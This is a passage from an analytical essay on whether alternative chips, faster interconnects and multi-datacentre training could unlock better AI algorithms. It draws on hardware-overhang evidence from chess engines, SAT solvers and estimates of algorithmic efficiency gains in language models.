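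Memory stops much larger models from running on this hardware. The 370-million-parameter model uses 24 chips, or about 15 million parameters per chip. At that rate, a 100-billion-parameter model would need around 6,500 chips, and Hala Point, Intel's large Loihi 2 system, has 1,152. Richter and colleagues call the design the only billion-parameter language model on neuromorphic hardware, but their hardware figures are for the 370-million-parameter version. *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024), which introduced the model, acknowledges that it was not tested at 100 billion parameters or more for lack of compute.

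Much larger spiking models exist, but they run on GPUs. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes two, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, that researchers built by converting existing models and training them further on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. The further training took less than 2% of the usual data, and the resulting models match many open transformers. The 7-billion-parameter model's energy saving of more than 40-fold is theoretical, according to *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026). Most of the learning took place in the original models, so the results show that a large model can tolerate spikes but not that spiking networks learn well.

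### Computing in memory, with light and with noise

In analog in-memory computing, the memory does the multiplication. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies input voltages to the rows, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents on a shared column wire add up. The chip therefore computes a matrix-vector product in one step, without moving the weights.

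GPUs perform this operation worst, so the potential saving is large. However, electrical noise limits the precision, and the chip needs converters to turn digital inputs into voltages and to turn the resulting currents back into numbers. Training is even more demanding because it rewrites the weights at every step, often by tiny amounts. Every weight also needs its own cell, including weights in experts that a given token doesn't use. Patel and Singh describe analog devices as early-stage compared with digital accelerators.

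Digital versions of in-memory computing are more mature. SK Hynix, a memory manufacturer, puts multipliers next to the banks of its memory chips and has used these chips to run the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model at about 330 tokens a second for one user. In research designs that combine such memory with a GPU, the memory handles attention and the GPU handles the large matrix products. These chips would cut the cost of running ordinary transformers, so they give rival methods no special advantage.

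Optical chips also multiply matrices, by sending light through a mesh of adjustable components. The multiplication takes very little energy, but noise again limits precision, and reaching 16 bits has required partly digital designs. Light is also poorly suited to the nonlinear steps between multiplications, so the chip usually converts the signal to electricity and back, and these conversions consume most of its energy.

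There is also no practical optical memory, so the parameters still have to come from electronic memory. Patel and Singh cite an older estimate that reading 64 bits, or four BF16 parameters, from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation takes a few. If the chip uses each parameter only once per fetch, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save only a percent or two of the total. Batching increases the saving, and a modelling study of transformers on optical hardware found benefits mainly for large models and large batches.

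The optical demonstrations in their survey are much smaller than that. A 2017 chip recognised spoken vowels, and a 2021 accelerator for image convolutions performed 11 trillion operations a second, compared with 4,000 trillion for a Rubin GPU. Companies that set out to compute with light have mostly found customers for optical links between chips instead.

Thermodynamic computing would use the random thermal noise in a circuit to draw samples from a probability distribution, a task that takes an ordinary chip many steps of arithmetic. This would save almost nothing in a transformer, because sampling is a tiny part of its computation. For each token, a 70-billion-parameter model performs about 140 billion operations to calculate the probabilities and then makes one random choice. Thermodynamic chips would help models that spend most of their time sampling, such as energy-based models, which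 assign an energy to each possible output and favour outputs with low energy. Advocates of thermodynamic computing therefore have to show both that the chips work and that such models can rival transformers on text.

### Chips built only for transformers

According to Patel and Singh, start-ups including Etched and d-Matrix are instead designing chips specifically for transformers. Such a chip can leave out circuits that transformers don't need and use the space for arithmetic or memory.

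This would be an extreme case of the specialisation that worries Hooker. If a specialised chip ran transformers at a fifth of the cost of a GPU, a rival method that still needed GPUs would have to do the same job with less than a fifth of the compute to be cheaper. A new method that reduced compute by a factor of 7.2, the estimated gain from the transformer, would then reduce costs by a factor of only about 1.4. Many developers might decide that switching wasn't worth the trouble.

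Widespread use of transformer-only chips would also shrink the hardware overhang, because those chips would be of little use for a brain-like algorithm such as the one Byrnes expects.

Most AI hardware is still flexible. GPUs bring in about 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators, and transformers keep changing. A chip hardwired for the attention mechanisms of 2023 would suit the leading open models of 2026 poorly. Two Google DeepMind engineers, writing on Computer Architecture Today, suggest YouTube's video chip as a safer example to follow, because its designers hardwired only the computationally heavy steps that rarely change. In AI, the obvious such step is large matrix multiplication, which GPUs and TPUs already specialise in. That probably limits how much cheaper a transformer-only chip can be.

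### Why buyers and chip makers wait for each other

Companies rarely publish what a single chip costs to design, but the sums they raise suggest that entering the market now costs much more than the $30 million to $80 million per chip that Hooker reported in 2020. Lightmatter, which develops optical processors and links, had raised $850 million by October 2025. That money pays for several products, software and staff, but a start-up with a new kind of chip needs these too. Large vendors now release a new accelerator roughly every year, so a newcomer that takes three years to develop a chip has to beat hardware several generations ahead of what was on sale when it started.

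Immature software can slow a chip even when it runs the same algorithms as its competitors. AMD advertises its MI300X at 1,307 teraFLOPS in BF16, while NVIDIA's H100 is rated at about 990. In independent tests that Patel and Singh cite, the MI300X reached only about 620 and was slower than the H100, mainly because AMD's software libraries were less mature. A chip for an unfamiliar algorithm would start with even less software and have fewer programmers to improve it.

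A buyer wants evidence that the new algorithm works at scale before ordering thousands of unfamiliar chips, but producing that evidence can require those chips. A method that needed as many operations as LLaMA 3-70B but ran at a tenth of the efficiency would take 440 days to train instead of 44 on the same number of chips. The Google DeepMind engineers describe a deadlock in which nobody uses an alternative because it lacks support, and it lacks support because nobody uses it.

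The deadlock is weaker for small tests at equal numbers of operations, because researchers can run these for any method that works on a GPU. Saunders and colleagues didn't need a neuromorphic chip for theirs. Investors would have a good reason to pay for a chip if a new method won at several sizes, but the spiking results are a reason to wait.

Engineers can also test a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) before paying for a custom chip. An FPGA can show that a design works, but its memory is too slow to show how well a method scales. AMD's Alveo U280, a common model, reads its fastest memory at about 460 gigabytes a second, while the Rubin GPU reads its memory over 40 times as fast.

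Companies that design chips for their own use avoid part of the problem, because the buyer and the designer share the risk. Google does this with its TPUs, and Amazon has built a cluster of about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips to train and run Anthropic's models. A guaranteed customer isn't always enough, though. Tesla wound down its own training computer, Dojo, in 2025, and Elon Musk called the second generation an "evolutionary dead end". Companies that make chips for themselves also tend to design them for the models they already run.

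### Whether AI can shorten the cycle

The Google DeepMind engineers suggest using AI to search for algorithms and chip designs that work well together, but report no results. This could help when a new algorithm and a new chip are worthwhile only together, because the search could evaluate the pair in simulation before anyone made the chip. A simulation can estimate speed and energy use fairly well, but someone still has to train the new model to find out how good it is, and a large training run would be far too slow in simulation.

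Kernel writing is easier to automate. A program can check a new kernel's output against a slow, correct version and then time it, which gives an AI system the quick, reliable feedback that reinforcement learning needs. The kernel by Lu and colleagues shows how much a kernel can matter. It made half-sparse matrices faster than dense ones during generation, on GPUs where they had previously been slower. If AI can produce kernels of this quality for any new operation within hours, researchers will be able to test unusual methods much more fairly. Capsule networks would have benefited, because they had no fast kernels when they appeared.

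Even a perfect kernel can't exceed a chip's memory bandwidth or make its matrix units skip scattered zeros. Removing those limits requires new chips, which take time to manufacture and test however quickly AI designs them. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce, and the International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. For the next few years, AI will therefore probably help methods that lack good software more than methods that need a new kind of chip.

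## Whether faster links and larger datacentres allow better models

Chips for unusual algorithms have struggled to find buyers, but ordinary AI chips get faster links with almost every generation, and companies connect more of them each year. These larger, faster networks might only let developers train and run bigger versions of existing models. They might also allow a method that today's networks are too slow for, which would be a new source of sudden progress.

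### How developers divide a training run among chips

Developers split training across chips in several ways, usually in combination. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. Before every update, the groups add up their gradients, the lists of how each parameter should change, so that the copies stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers and passes its results to the chip with the next layers. In tensor parallelism, the chips split every parameter matrix between them and combine their partial results after every one or two matrix products. In expert parallelism, which applies only to mixtures of experts, each chip holds different experts and receives the tokens routed to them.

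Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, derive how much data each method moves. Take a model with N parameters and L layers of width d, trained on b tokens per update, with the work split p ways. The chips together receive about this many numbers per update:

- data: 2N(p − 1)
- pipeline: 2bd(p − 1)
- tensor: 4Lbd(p − 1), when p is small
- expert: 2bd(L − 1)(p − 1)/p

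For example, suppose 4,096 GPUs train a model with 121 billion parameters and 100 layers of width 12,288, on 4 million tokens per update. The developers split the work 64 ways by data, 8 ways by layer and 8 ways within each layer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the developers of Falcon-180B used the same division. With two bytes per number, each chip receives the following amounts (the last row is for a mixture of experts of the same shape, split 8 ways, that sends each token to one expert):

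| Method | Gigabytes per chip per update | Seconds at 50 GB/s (between servers) | Seconds at 450 GB/s (within a server) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 7.4 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Pipeline | 0.3 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Tensor | 67 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| Expert | 4.2 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

On H100s at 40% of their peak speed, the arithmetic for one update takes about 1.8 seconds. Tensor parallelism between servers would add as much as 1.3 seconds, and the chips can't easily do other work during this delay because each layer needs the previous layer's combined result. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within groups of chips that have very fast links. Expert traffic grows with the number of experts per token, so a model that uses eight experts per token could need several times the amount in the table.

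Pipeline parallelism sends the least data, but the later chips are idle until the first results reach them. With 8 stages and 32 portions of data, each chip is idle for 7/39, or 18%, of the time. Newer schedules fill nearly all of that time with work whose results aren't needed immediately.

### How link speed limits generation

Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast the network would let DeepSeek-V3 write. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and processes about 32 tokens at a time. Each token is a vector of about 7,000 numbers. It goes to nine experts at one byte per number, and the results come back at two bytes per number. Over a 400-gigabit link, which carries 50 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes

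(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes / 50 GB/s = 120.96 microseconds

The chips alternate between two batches, computing on one while they exchange data for the other, so each layer takes two exchanges. For 61 layers, this takes 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to about 67 tokens a second. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs that can each send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. There, the exchange takes 6.72 microseconds and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second.

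Both figures are theoretical upper bounds on generation speed, and the faster one is less realistic. Zhao and colleagues left out latency, the fixed delay before data arrives, and most of the work of attention, which usually takes longer than anything else when the text is long. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put latency at around 10 microseconds when eight GPUs in a server combine their results. Adding 10 microseconds to each exchange would lower the slower limit from 67 to 63 tokens a second and the faster one from 1,200 to about 490. A rack of 72 chips also can't give each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts its own chip.

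Software can also raise the speed. DeepSeek-V3 has a small extra module that predicts upcoming tokens. The main model checks several predictions at once, so one pass through the layers can produce more than one token.

### How speed becomes capability

A faster link lets a model write the same text sooner. This matters for reasoning models, which give better answers when they write more before answering. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 25 minutes at 67 tokens a second and 83 seconds at 1,200. Few users would wait 25 minutes, but a company could offer a model that takes 83 seconds as an ordinary product.

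Speed also matters in reinforcement learning, where the model has to finish its attempts before a program can grade them. If each attempt takes 50,000 tokens and training needs 1,000 consecutive rounds, generation alone takes 8.6 days at 67 tokens a second and 12 hours at 1,200. More chips would allow more attempts per round but not shorten each attempt. Developers can overlap the rounds, but then they train the model partly on attempts by an older version of itself.

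With faster links, a developer could fit longer attempts or more rounds into the same number of weeks. The benefit is probably smaller than an 18-fold speedup suggests. Dario Amodei reports that scores rise with the logarithm of training time. If so, 18 times as much training improves scores only about a quarter more than 10 times as much does. The developer also has to pay for the extra tokens. OpenAI released o1 and DeepSeek released R1 before racks like the NVL72 were in wide use, so slow links did not prevent the discovery of the method.

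### Whether a rack's memory limits the size of models

Some forecasters argue that the memory of one tightly linked group of chips limits the size of model that a company can serve cheaply, so larger racks allow larger models. They reason that in a mixture of experts, a batch of many users' tokens uses nearly all the experts, so the chips have to read almost every parameter at each step. A Rubin GPU takes 15 milliseconds to read all 288 gigabytes of its memory, and 72 of them working in parallel take the same time to read all of theirs. A larger group can therefore run a larger model at the same speed if its links keep up. When a model is too large for the group, its tokens have to cross the slower network in every layer, and limits like DeepSeek's 67 tokens a second apply.

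If half the memory is for parameters, at four bits each, and the rest is for users' texts, the limits are:

| Group of chips | Memory (terabytes) | Largest model (trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 13 | 13 |
| Rack of 72 Rubin GPUs | 21 | 21 |
| Planned Rubin Ultra NVL576 | about 150 | about 150 |

The models of the past two years only partly fit the argument. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at eight bits, more than the memory of an eight-GPU H100 server, yet DeepSeek served the model by spreading its experts over many servers. A server's memory therefore affects the speed and cost of serving a model, not whether a company can serve it at all. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1.4 terabytes at four bits, which is too much for one H100 server but about a tenth of a GB200 rack's memory.

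From DeepSeek-V3 to K3, the largest open models grew about fourfold, while the memory in each of NVIDIA's linked groups of chips grew about 20-fold. Training compute probably held the models back more than memory did. By the usual rule that training data should grow in proportion to model size, a model 20 times larger needs 400 times the compute. Memory also does not seem to have been decisive for Google, which since 2023 has been able to connect 8,960 TPU v5p chips in one pod, with about 860 terabytes of memory, without gaining an obvious lead. However, each TPU connects directly only to its neighbours, which slows the all-to-all traffic that mixture-of-experts models create. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also don't publish the sizes of their best models, so open models are an imperfect test.

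Developers have also found ways to need less of this memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps some of its parameters in two lookup tables totalling 203 gigabytes. The rows it needs depend only on the text so far, so a program can start fetching them before the model reaches the layer that uses them. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (Huang and Liu, 2026) moved both tables to ordinary solid-state disks. The table for layer 14 worked without any cache, because a disk read takes 2 to 4 milliseconds and the earlier layers take about 9. The table for layer 1 had to be read within 0.3 milliseconds, so it needed a small cache on the GPU. With four disks, the average time per token rose by at most 1.4%. This method doesn't work for experts, because the model selects them only when a token reaches their layer.

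New racks have removed an obstacle to serving very large models, but the evidence doesn't show that a lack of such racks was holding back many better models. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory may also limit how many of these racks companies can buy.

### Limits on very large training runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could get before moving data took longer than arithmetic. They assumed a three-month run. Developers rarely train for more than six months because they fear the model will be out of date when it is finished.

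The hardest limit comes from latency. A model with N parameters needs about 20N tokens of training data. With B tokens per update, that means 20N/B updates, which have to run in order. Within an update, the layers also have to run in order, with two matrix products per layer on the way forward and two on the way back. If each takes at least t seconds, including communication, and the run lasts T seconds, then

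4 × layers × t × 20N/B ≤ T

N ≤ T × B / (80 × layers × t)

Epoch AI uses a t of 9 microseconds, 120 layers and 4 million tokens per update. With these values, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. More chips would not help, because each step must wait for the previous one to finish.

Efficiency falls long before that, because of bandwidth. When a server handles one block of a parameter matrix, its arithmetic grows with the block's area, but its traffic grows with the block's side length. An eight-GPU H100 server needs a block about 26,400 numbers wide, and about 590 tokens at a time, to avoid waiting for data. These minimums limit how many servers can share an update. For a model with 13 trillion parameters, 100 layers and 4 million tokens per update, the limit is about 310,000 servers, or 2.5 million GPUs, which could perform about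 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. A bigger model doesn't raise the limit enough, because the number of blocks grows in proportion to the model's size, while the compute it needs grows with the square of its size.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph then simulated possible improvements, and Epoch AI added one based on newer research about batch size, the number of tokens per update:

| Change from H100 servers | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
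|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| In-server link speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Same hardware, batches that grow faster with scale | 3 × 10³⁰ |

A change in training method thus raises the maximum training run more than faster links alone. The maximum grows with the square of the batch size, but batches can't usefully grow without limit. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and beyond a critical size, more tokens barely improve that estimate. Nobody has published reliable measurements of the critical size for the largest models. Under the most optimistic batch-size rule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tried, the maximum rises to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

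Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the bandwidth limit. It estimates that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year. If that pace has continued, the largest run of late 2026 used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it holds, runs will reach the bandwidth limit around the end of 2027 and the latency limit in the early 2030s. These dates are rough, since companies no longer report their compute and some of it goes to reinforcement learning, which is easier to divide.

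The bandwidth limit is also probably out of date, because it assumes groups of eight GPUs, while current racks link 72. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled H100 servers with fast links between them, latency replaced bandwidth as the main constraint and limited efficient runs to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

However, arithmetic is improving faster than links. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (Prasanna, 2026) estimates that the bytes a GPU can exchange with other chips per operation fall by 11 to 16% a year. Prasanna works for a network operator, which benefits if customers worry about this. The decline has been slower within a rack. The H100 can exchange 0.91 bytes per thousand BF16 operations and the Rubin GPU 0.75, a fall of 18% in about four years. The fall is larger for eight-bit arithmetic, because Rubin's speed has risen more there.

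### Training in several datacentres

Electric power may limit a single site at about the same scale. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that a network of sites across the United States could reach 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but developers can't keep making runs longer.

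Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on 10 gigawatts of chips, spread over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The sites use data parallelism, so they exchange gradients once per update. With 1.1 billion tokens per update, the run takes 1.8 million updates, and each can last 4.8 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. Light travels the length of the fibre in 24 milliseconds. At 6 petabits a second, an exchange for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes about 220 milliseconds in total, so the run lasts at most 5% longer than on one site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

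The batch size is the weak point, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the run would need 17 times as many updates, with only 0.27 seconds for each, and a 220-millisecond exchange per update could make the run about 80% longer. The link speed is also 15 times the 400 terabits a second that Microsoft's network for AI training supports, according to *Multicluster training*.

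Smaller versions already work. The same page reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, and Epoch AI says that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. Aigazine's *Decentralized AI training* reports that NVIDIA tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96% of single-site speed.

If the links are much slower, developers have to change the algorithm. In DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, the sites exchange data only occasionally:

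1. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of updates, often 30.
2. It calculates how far its parameters have moved and sends the difference.
3. A program averages the differences, applies the average as one large update with momentum, and sends the result back to every site.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary data parallelism on the same number of tokens. The table gives the change in loss for two, four and eight separate copies of the model. The last column converts the result for eight copies into extra compute, based on how fast loss fell with model size under ordinary data parallelism.

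| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies | Extra compute to make up for 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 57% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 41% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 26% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. At 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo achieved a lower loss than ordinary training with less than a hundredth of the communication. Part of that improvement is unrelated to communication, because DiLoCo's occasional large update lowered the loss by up to 0.4% even with a single copy of the model. Compared with single-copy DiLoCo, eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters needed about 38% more compute, rather than 26%.

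*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train copies of a model without making them wait for one another. If one copy's chips fail, the others carry on, and the missing copy catches up later. In simulations with 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, a run with eight copies did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that drops failed chips. A model with 5 billion parameters scored about the same on standard tests with either method.

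The method can also use chips of different generations and add spare ones partway through training. In one experiment, the number of chips quadrupled whenever extra ones were available, and the run finished in 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for ordinary training with the same extra chips.

Google DeepMind (2026) used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Sending that model's parameters once takes 38 seconds at 5 gigabits a second, so an exchange after every update would be far too slow.

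The models in these experiments are still far smaller than the largest commercial models, which have trillions of parameters. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) points out that most studies compare only the loss and report little about how the models perform after fine-tuning. Douillard and colleagues found no harm to later training, but at small scale. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* notes that the occasional exchanges in the original method still need a lot of bandwidth and work poorly when some machines are slow.

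The same techniques let volunteers train models over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such projects are growing about 20-fold a year but are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade.

### New algorithms or larger versions of old ones

Better links and larger datacentres mostly let companies do more with existing algorithms, such as generating the same text sooner, serving a larger mixture of experts, or training the same kind of model with more compute. Mixtures of experts are the closest example of an algorithm that needed better links, because they send so much data between chips. But DeepSeek trained a very successful one even though its H800s had weak links.

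Researchers have adapted algorithms to slow networks more than they have waited for faster ones. DiLoCo needs less bandwidth because it uses a different training rule, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect larger batches and shallower models to extend the limits further than new interconnects would. This supports the views that hardware and algorithms adapt to each other and that much of the remaining work is engineering.

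Reinforcement learning on very long attempts is the most likely exception. Some tasks may need attempts of millions of tokens, and generating a million tokens takes over four hours at 67 tokens a second but 14 minutes at 1,200. If training on long attempts taught models something that training on shorter ones can't, faster links would give models a new ability without a new algorithm. Developers could foresee the faster hardware, but not how much models would learn from it.

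Training a model across several datacentres also adds to hardware overhang in Zach Stein-Perlman's sense, the room to scale up training quickly. A company that can link its existing datacentres can start a much larger run without waiting for a new campus, if it is willing to use chips that now serve its users.

Spreading chips over many distant sites could also create a new hardware lottery. Companies could train a larger transformer than any single campus allows, but Epoch AI notes that a method that needs constant communication would run only on a single site. Some proposals for continual learning, which would update a system's parameters after every experience, might be such methods.

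## How much capability better algorithms draw from the same hardware

If a hardware overhang exists, a better algorithm would get far more capability out of existing computers. Researchers can't measure this gain before the algorithm is invented, but they can measure the gains from past algorithms, either by running new software on old computers or by estimating how much compute an old method would have needed to match a new one.

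### Chess on a 1994 desktop computer

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program. He used Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that chooses moves by searching possible continuations. He imitated slower computers by reducing the number of positions it could examine, and had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. He then converted the search limits into MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and looked up when processors reached those speeds.

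Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The chess program Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on 2019 hardware. Its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). An Intel 486 desktop processor from 1994 ran at 70 MIPS. Hippke estimated the gap between old and new programs at a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

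*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) redid the dating using measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on old processors. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer, while the PC programs of the time reached it only around 2006. The gap is still about ten years, although the speeds used for years before 2000 could be a few times too high or too low.

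So in chess, there was enough hardware years before there was software to use it. This result applies only partly to AI, because Stockfish 8 needs no training, while a computer fast enough to run a neural network may be far too slow to have trained it. Some networks would also be too large for an old computer's memory, which Hippke's experiment did not limit realistically.

### Whether new programs suit only new machines

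Paul Christiano asked Hippke for the reverse test, an old program on new hardware, as part of a wider question about how much progress in chess programs comes from adapting to bigger computers. If a new program is better mainly because it exploits fast machines, its advantage should shrink on slow ones, so less of that advantage would have been available in 1994.

Both men first favoured Fritz, a leading program of 1997, but it could not connect to modern testing software. Hippke tried Rebel 6 instead, but it lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, so he could not measure the gap between them. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compares two engines closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older one needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over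 the same period. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, in line with Hippke's own estimate that algorithms account for 50 to 70% of the gain in rating. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

Answering Christiano's question would require running the same two programs at both speeds, which these tests didn't do, but there are some clues. In the 2021 data, Stockfish 8 lost a total of 97 points over Hippke's first four halvings of compute and 899 over the last four. He believes that developers mostly test changes in quick games where the program still examines a few million positions per move, and that nobody tunes it for much less. On machines as slow as the 386 processors of the late 1980s, the gap between old and new programs narrows.

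Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, is a clearer case of an algorithm whose advantage depends on fast hardware. Programs of this type can beat classical ones on modern hardware, but at the speed of a 1990s Pentium, Leela needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8, a classical program, to reach the same rating.

### The SAT time leap

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran both old and new SAT solvers on both old and new hardware. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to find true and false values for a logical formula's variables that make the whole formula true, or to show that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, among other things. The researchers gave each solver 200 problems, with 15 minutes per problem. The table shows how many each of the three old and three new solvers finished.

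| | Solvers from 1996, 2001 and 2003 | Solvers from 2016, 2019 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 73, 48, 37 | 106, 98, 77 |
| Computer from 2019 | 76, 71, 93 | 188, 190, 195 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, so Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have contributed at least as much as hardware.

The table is also relevant to Christiano's question. On average, new software alone adds 41 solved problems, and new hardware alone adds 27. Together they add 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The oldest solver solved only three more problems on hardware 20 years newer, while one of the 2019 solvers solved 118 more. One likely reason is that some modern techniques do a lot of extra calculation during the search to simplify the problem, which suits processors whose arithmetic is much faster than their memory.

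The number of solved problems is a crude measure because it depends on how many problems in the set happen to be just easy enough to solve. The researchers also chose problems that were not too hard for the old machine or too easy for the new one, and they warn that other sets might give different results. Still, the best software of 2019 solved far fewer problems on a 1999 computer than on a modern one.

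### The parts of a 22,000-fold gain

The best-known estimate for language models is much larger. Ho and colleagues studied hundreds of published models in 2024 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months. If that applied at every scale, one 2012 computer running 2023 methods would do the work of 22,000 such computers running 2012 methods.

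To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Changes such as better normalisation, position encoding and optimisers each saved less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers raises the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

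According to Gundlach and colleagues, two changes save more compute the more of it a developer uses. One is the move from LSTMs to transformers. The other is Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 correction to Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

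They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the transformer contributes a factor of 352, the correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. The transformer and the correction make up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Better data and smaller innovations might account for the remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000.

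### Why old hardware can't use such a gain

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show how little of the gain a small machine can use. For the part of the loss that training can remove, with C as training compute, they are:

LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with budget B. Dividing by B gives the gain:

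gain = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) · B^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ · B^0.39

The gain grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the budget:

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM loss at the same compute | Transformer loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 2.80 | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.47 | 1.83 | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.81 | 1.19 | 540 |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 0.78 | 3,200 |

A GPU of the sort that Coates and colleagues used in 2013, running at 10¹² operations a second, performs about 10¹⁸ operations in twelve days. If transformers had been known then, one such GPU running a transformer for that long would have matched 91 running LSTMs. The 3,200-fold gain in the last row requires about 10²² operations, which would have taken the same GPU 317 years.

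The same arithmetic makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. If developers stopped inventing anything and simply trained larger mixture-of-experts transformers each year, their methods would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The same methods would show no improvement relative to ordinary transformers if the experts are counted as a constant twofold gain.

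### How far the small experiments can be trusted

Only the first row of the table lies within the range of the LSTM experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by a co-author of the 2024 estimate, points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusions about 2023 rest on an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude. If a method's advantage grows with scale in the tested range, it might still stop growing at larger scales.

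Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the total gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger and kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version, so their share is a more robust result than the total.

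The measured gain also depends on which architecture the transformer is compared with. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better methods for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The results for recurrent networks that train in parallel suggest this, since a modernised LSTM caught up with the transformer at around 3 billion parameters. On the other hand, the small models read only 128 tokens at a time, so the experiments could not measure any advantage transformers have on long texts.

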